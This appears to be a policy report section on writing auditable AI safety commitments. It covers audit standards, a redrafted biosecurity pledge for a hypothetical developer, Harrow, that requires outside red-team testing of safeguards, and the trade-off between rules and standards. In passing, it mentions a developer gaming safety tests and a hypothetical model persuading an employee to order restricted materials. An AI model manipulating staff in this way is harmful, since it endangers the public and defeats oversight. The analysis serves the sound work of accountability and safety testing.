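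Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), found that models' interpretations changed with the wording of the question and with the method used to turn their output into an answer. Choi warned that a judge could try several versions and report the one that gave the desired result. Purushothama, Min and colleagues, in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

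Other experiments make AI models look better. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a car accident case that researchers had earlier given to 61 federal judges. GPT-5 applied the legally correct rule every time, while the judges did so only about half the time. But that case had a correct answer under existing law, and there is often no settled answer about whether safeguards are "adequate" against which to check a model's judgment.

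The best models of late 2026 are newer than any tested in these studies and may be less sensitive to phrasing. That would make them more useful as judges, but it wouldn't make them independent. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the opinions of three models are less independent than they seem. A company's own model might also favour the company's way of thinking about risk.

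A panel whose judges always agree can be less accurate than one whose judges often disagree. Suppose half of a group of commitments were kept, and each of three judges gives the right verdict 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time, although their alpha is only about 0.16. If they all make the same mistakes, alpha is 1, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

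People can share mistakes too. Former employees of AI companies may all accept the industry's idea of normal testing, and campaigners may all assume the worst about a missing document. Token holders in a prediction market have a financial reason to vote with the expected majority. Discussion before a vote can also spread a mistake if junior members follow a confident colleague. Zhu's study of framework revisions has a similar risk, because it used Claude models to check classifications that another Claude model had begun.

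Harrow could reduce these risks by choosing judges from different backgrounds, such as a security engineer, a contract lawyer and someone from an affected industry, and having each record a verdict and reasons before they confer. An AI model could take part if someone outside the company chose the model and set several phrasings of the question in advance. If the judges disagreed about what the company had done, better access to its records might settle it. If they agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether the company's actions were "adequate", more investigation wouldn't help, and the company would need to rewrite the promise before its next release.

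## How to write a commitment that can be audited

A company can make a safety commitment auditable by stating who must do what by when, who decides whether they did it, and on what evidence. It should also test the wording on independent readers before publishing it. Auditors' existing rules about what they can check are a good starting point. But precise wording has drawbacks, and a vague promise can protect the public better than a precise one if an independent expert with real access applies it.

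### What auditors need before they give an opinion

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers checks on anything other than past financial information, such as a company's environmental programmes. Before accepting such a job, an auditor must establish that there are "suitable criteria" for judging the company, that readers of the audit report can see those criteria, and that the necessary evidence will probably be available.

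Suitable criteria have five characteristics. The meanings in the table come from ISAE 3000, and the examples are invented.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers make decisions | A hospital choosing a model learns more from the number of successful attacks than from the hours Harrow spent testing |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could change those decisions | A test that uses only English misses attackers who write in other languages |
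| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results | "Skilled testers" is too loose, but "testers with two years' paid experience of attacking AI models" is not |
| Neutrality | The criteria don't favour one result | Harrow must not choose the test questions after seeing which ones its model refuses |
| Understandability | The intended readers can follow the result | "The testers got past the safeguards in two days" is clearer to a customer than "the model scored 0.62" |

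ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, specifies that reliability requires agreement only among similarly qualified auditors, so a biologist and a tax accountant needn't reach the same conclusion.

Under ISAE 3000, vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. So if Harrow asks an auditor to confirm that its safeguards are "adequate" without defining the word, the auditor should normally refuse. The auditor could still report on whether Harrow ran a ten-day test, as long as the report makes clear that it doesn't cover adequacy.

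The five characteristics can conflict. Two auditors will easily agree on how many hours Harrow spent testing, but that figure is weak evidence of safety. A company that wants a clean audit has a reason to promise things that are easy to count, so readers should check relevance first. IAASB considers an audit more likely to serve a rational purpose if its intended users helped to select the criteria, so Harrow could ask hospitals, regulators and its critics to comment on a draft.

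Harrow should also specify whether it will pay for "reasonable assurance" or "limited assurance", since customers could easily mistake one for the other. For reasonable assurance, an auditor does enough work to state a conclusion directly, such as "Harrow ran the tests". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether it found anything to suggest that Harrow hadn't run them.

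### The parts of a commitment

Auditors often turn a broad aim into controls, which are specific steps that a reviewer can mark as done or not done. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that aims to keep its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, accurate after release. The controls include assigning two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The company could do all of this and still have an inaccurate safety case. Reviewers can therefore use controls to check whether a company complied with its framework, but they need a separate review to judge whether the framework is good enough.

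A single commitment needs nine parts if an outsider is to check it.

| Part | What the text should state | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The company, its subsidiaries and the officer responsible | A subsidiary releases the model and the parent denies making any promise about it |
| Trigger | Which models and events start the duty, and how to treat a model that nobody has measured | OpenAI tied safeguards to long-range autonomy, on its own reading, but had no threshold for it |
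| Act | A step that an outsider can mark as done or not done | The White House signers promised to test models but not to act on the results |
| Deadline | A date or a number of days | Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro report three weeks after release |
| Evidence | Which records the company will keep, for how long and who can see them | Outsiders couldn't check how much compute OpenAI gave its Superalignment team |
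| Exceptions | Every case in which the duty doesn't apply | xAI explained after a release that its limit on lying didn't cover a coding model |
| Judge | Who decides, and who appoints and pays that person | The Seoul signers may continue "only if they assess" the risk as acceptable |
| Rule for doubt | How the judge should choose between readings | OpenAI and its critics each chose their own reading of "20%" |
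| Changes | How readers will learn about every altered duty | Google DeepMind dropped a numerical example and called the result "sharpened" |

The parts on a responsible party and access to evidence come from ISAE 3000, and the part on acts that a reviewer can mark as done comes from Homewood and colleagues. The procedure for changes builds on a proposal by Zhu. The other parts are new proposals based on the disputes in the table and on forecasters' resolution criteria.

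Evidence needs the most thought because, as ARI warned, enforcement of SB 53 will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Homewood and colleagues rank the sources a reviewer could use by how confidential they are. Organisation charts rank low, board minutes and staff interviews medium, and system logs and test results high. If two promises would protect the public equally well, a company should choose the one an auditor can check using less confidential records. It should also state how long it will keep those records, because an auditor can't check test logs that the company deleted after 90 days.

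An outside auditor to judge compliance may be hard to find. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed its yearly outside audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

### An order for resolving doubt

Careful drafting won't remove every doubt, so the commitment should tell the judge what to consider and in what order. The following order is a proposal that combines rules from contract, treaty and administrative law:

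1. The words of the commitment and its definitions.
2. The rest of the document and the commitment's stated purpose.
3. Any clarification that the company published before the event in dispute.
4. If doubt remains, the reasonable reading that is less favourable to the company.

Suppose Harrow promises that an "outside team" will test its model, then hires a firm that owns 3% of Harrow's shares. If the promise doesn't define "outside", the judge would ask what the test is for. Independence is clearly part of the purpose, but a 3% stake may be too small to threaten it. If Harrow had announced a year earlier that it would accept testers with stakes below 5%, the judge should apply that threshold, and otherwise should rule against Harrow.

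People who hold any of the five views on vague promises would object to some part of this. Someone who thinks voluntary promises bind no one would object to having a judge at all. Harrow can meet that objection by labelling as an aim any sentence it doesn't want to be held to.

People who favor interpreting ambiguity against the drafter would object that a company could use the third step to narrow its promise just before a release. The judge should therefore accept a clarification only if it fits the words of the commitment and the company published it before testing began. Any other clarification is a change and should go through the procedure for changes.

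A treaty lawyer would dislike separating words from purpose, since the Vienna Convention treats them as parts of one inquiry. A judge can consider the first two steps together without much harm, as long as both come before the company's own view. Forecasters, by contrast, worry that a judge could use purpose to overturn a clear test after the event. Under this order, a judge turns to purpose only when the words leave doubt.

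Supporters of deference have the most serious objection. If something happens that nobody foresaw, no earlier clarification can exist, and the company's engineers may be the only people who understand the problem. They could still give evidence, but under this order their reading wouldn't prevail just because it was reasonable. The company will sometimes lose a case it deserved to win on the science, but the alternative is to let companies decide what their promises meant after breaking them.

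### Listing every change

A company must also be able to correct a bad commitment. When a company makes a material change to its framework, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to publish a justification, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

A developer can sincerely explain why it changed a commitment without telling readers what changed. If Harrow cut its tests from ten days to five, it could write, "We have updated our testing commitments to reflect experience", which gives a reason but doesn't reveal the cut. Zhu found that most material changes weren't fully identified in companies' own accounts, and proposes that developers list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text.

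His data give this some support. Across eight revisions, companies that listed more separate items tended to leave a smaller share of changes unidentified (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The length of the explanation had a weaker correlation with that share (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

A marked-up copy showing every edit is more reliable than a summary. When Anthropic updated its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the changelog and version history didn't identify two of them. However, the marked-up copy didn't make clear whether two of the changes strengthened or weakened the policy, and in a long document a reader could miss an important deletion among punctuation corrections. Companies should publish both a marked-up copy and a changelog. They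 should also keep old versions online. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers can't check its changelog against them.

### The pledge, redrafted

Suppose Harrow's current framework contains the sentence "We will deploy only with safeguards adequate to the risk." Below is a proposed auditable version for biological risks. Most of its figures are illustrative.

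Purpose: to prevent Harrow's models from materially helping anyone to make a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

1. Harrow and every company it controls will keep this commitment. Harrow's chief safety officer is responsible for it.
2. The commitment covers every new model, and every new version of a model, unless the model scores below 30% on the biology test in Annex A with its safeguards switched off. A model that has not taken the test is covered.
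3. Harrow will not deploy a covered model until two outside teams have each spent ten working days trying to get past its safeguards and neither has succeeded. A team succeeds if the model correctly answers at least three of ten questions that the reviewer has chosen and kept secret from Harrow.
4. "Deploy" means to give access to anyone outside Harrow, or to more than 50 of its staff, for any purpose except testing the model.
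5. These tests are a minimum. Harrow will not deploy a covered model if other evidence shows that its safeguards are inadequate for the purpose above.
6. The tests must end no more than 60 days before deployment. Harrow will publish both teams' reports by the day of deployment.
7. Harrow will keep all test records for five years and give the reviewer access to them and to its staff. If a record is missing, the reviewer will assume that Harrow did not meet the condition it would have proved.
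8. Harrow may remove details from the published reports only if they would help an attacker. It will explain what kind of detail it removed and why, and give the reviewer the full reports. There are no other exceptions.
9. The reviewer decides whether Harrow has kept this commitment. An outside body named in Annex B appoints the reviewer and both teams, and pays them from a fund that Harrow finances in advance.
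10. The reviewer will resolve doubt by considering, in order, the text, its context and purpose, and any clarification that Harrow published before testing began. If doubt remains, the reviewer will choose the reasonable reading less favourable to Harrow. If the reviewer raises a doubt before deployment, Harrow will wait up to ten working days for a decision.
11. Harrow may change this commitment by publishing, 30 days in advance, a marked-up copy and a list of every changed duty, with the direction of each change and the reason. The old text governs any model already in testing.

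The redraft is much narrower than the original sentence, which covered every kind of risk. Harrow would need separate commitments on cyberattacks and loss of control, and should tell readers if it hasn't written them. The figure of 50 people and part of the definition of "deploy" come from SB 53, whose definition excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation. The redraft adds widespread use by Harrow's own staff to that definition. The ten working days match Harrow's earlier definition of a serious weakness.

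Clause 2 makes Harrow responsible for measuring what its model can do, so it can't avoid the tests by not checking. Clause 5 deliberately keeps the idea of adequacy. The reviewer would have to decide whether evidence from outside the tests was strong enough to stop a release. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 probably couldn't give an opinion on that clause, but could on most of the others.

### A trial before publication

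The people who write a commitment know what they meant, so they are likely to miss a second meaning. Harrow should test the draft on people who had no part in writing it. It could write 30 invented cases, most of them borderline, and give them to nine graders with different backgrounds. Each grader would decide independently whether Harrow had kept the commitment and record which clause they based the decision on.

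Suppose that in one case a team gets past the safeguards on its ninth day, Harrow fixes the flaw overnight, the team fails on the tenth day, and Harrow deploys the model. Some graders would find a breach of clause 3 because a team succeeded. Others would find that Harrow kept its promise, because the team spent ten days on the model and the final safeguards held. If graders disagree in this way, Harrow should add a sentence: "If a team succeeds, Harrow may change the safeguards, and both teams will then start ten new working days."

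Harrow could use Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the graders agree across all the cases, but to find faulty clauses it should look at the cases where they disagree. It should test the rewritten draft on new graders and new cases, since the rewrite may have fixed only the problems that came up in the first test.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial with simulated readers. The researchers started with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. They had an AI model apply each rule in twelve ways based on legal canons, such as reading it narrowly or broadly. Other AI models then rewrote the five rules that caused the most disagreement, and the researchers tested the new versions on 5,000 real chatbot conversations not used in the rewriting.

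They measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of readers who reach each verdict. If all twelve readers agree, H is 0. If they split eleven to one, H is about 0.41, and if they split evenly, it is 1. For the rule that a response must "minimize long-term risks for humanity", H averaged 0.337. When the rule instead required the response to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity", the average fell to 0.016.

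Graders can agree more after a rule is revised because the rule is clearer or because it demands less. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The revision required only that they not "promote or condone" it, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The new rule is easier to apply partly because almost any reply complies, including a reply about cooking, which does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a company could weaken a promise in this way. Harrow should ask a second group of graders, who haven't seen the first group's verdicts, whether each rewritten clause requires less than the original.

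He and colleagues also gave five AI models the same instructions on how to interpret a rule. This generally reduced disagreement, although some instructions worked much better than others. The result modestly supports including a rule for resolving doubt in the commitment itself. People may respond differently from AI models, so a company shouldn't rely on a simulated trial alone.

### What precision costs

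A company can game a precise test. Harrow could train its model to refuse the kinds of question that testers usually ask, but leave other ways to get the same answers. Secret questions, testers whom Harrow doesn't choose and the general duty in clause 5 all make this harder. But keeping the questions secret conflicts with the auditors' rule that readers must be able to see the criteria. A reasonable compromise is to publish how the reviewer chooses the questions and marks the answers, but not the questions themselves.

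Precise rules can also delay useful changes. If Harrow finds a flaw during testing, the corrected clause 3 requires ten more days even for a trivial fix. Homewood and colleagues warn that rigid controls could slow a company's response to new risks. Harrow could let the reviewer approve a shorter test for minor fixes, though somebody would then have to decide what counts as minor. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and that review is a good time to replace a test that every model now passes.

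Outside checks create security risks too. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Harrow can limit these risks by logging which files a reviewer opens and showing the most sensitive records only on its own premises. The California Legislature allows developers to redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Clause 8 of the redraft is stricter because it doesn't allow redactions for trade secrets, so Harrow might have to describe its tests without revealing how it built the model.

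The 30% threshold in clause 2 may give a false impression of precision. Nobody knows that a model scoring 29% is safe, or that one scoring 31% is more dangerous. Harrow uses the figure to decide when to begin outside testing, and should explain that it isn't a measurement of risk. Harrow should also publish its reasons for choosing 30% and what evidence would make it change the number. If it has no good reasons, it should test every model.

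### When a vague standard is better

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit of 60, and standards, such as a duty to drive safely. The people who write a rule make most of the decisions in advance, such as what the limit should be, whereas a standard leaves more for a judge to decide afterwards, case by case. He et al. note that broad wording can adapt as circumstances change, but takes more work to interpret and is harder to enforce. They argue that the balance depends on which institutions exist to guard against misinterpretation.

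A rule is usually better if the same situation arises often and the facts are simple. Harrow will release many models, and anyone can check whether it published a report on the day of each release, so a promise to publish that day is better than a promise of "timely" publication. Rules are also better when the company judges its own compliance, because a vague word then gives the public almost no protection.

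A standard works better than a rule when the dangers are varied or poorly understood and a company could easily satisfy the letter of any rule. Suppose Harrow's model passes every biology test but, during an unrelated trial, persuades an employee to order restricted materials. No test in the redraft covers this, but a reviewer applying clause 5 could stop the release. The reviewer would need technical knowledge, full access to the records, independence from Harrow and the power to act before anyone was hurt. Nuclear regulators have most of these when they apply the "adequate protection" standard, but most AI commitments have no such reviewer.

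One choice California faces in implementing SB 53, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, is how detailed frameworks should be. That should depend on how much verification the state can provide. It should press for detailed rules if it relies mainly on what companies publish, but it can accept broader wording if it builds a body of expert reviewers, especially if they publish the reasons for their decisions. Other developers could learn from each published decision how the standard applies to another set of facts, and at its next annual review Harrow could write rules for the situations that recur.
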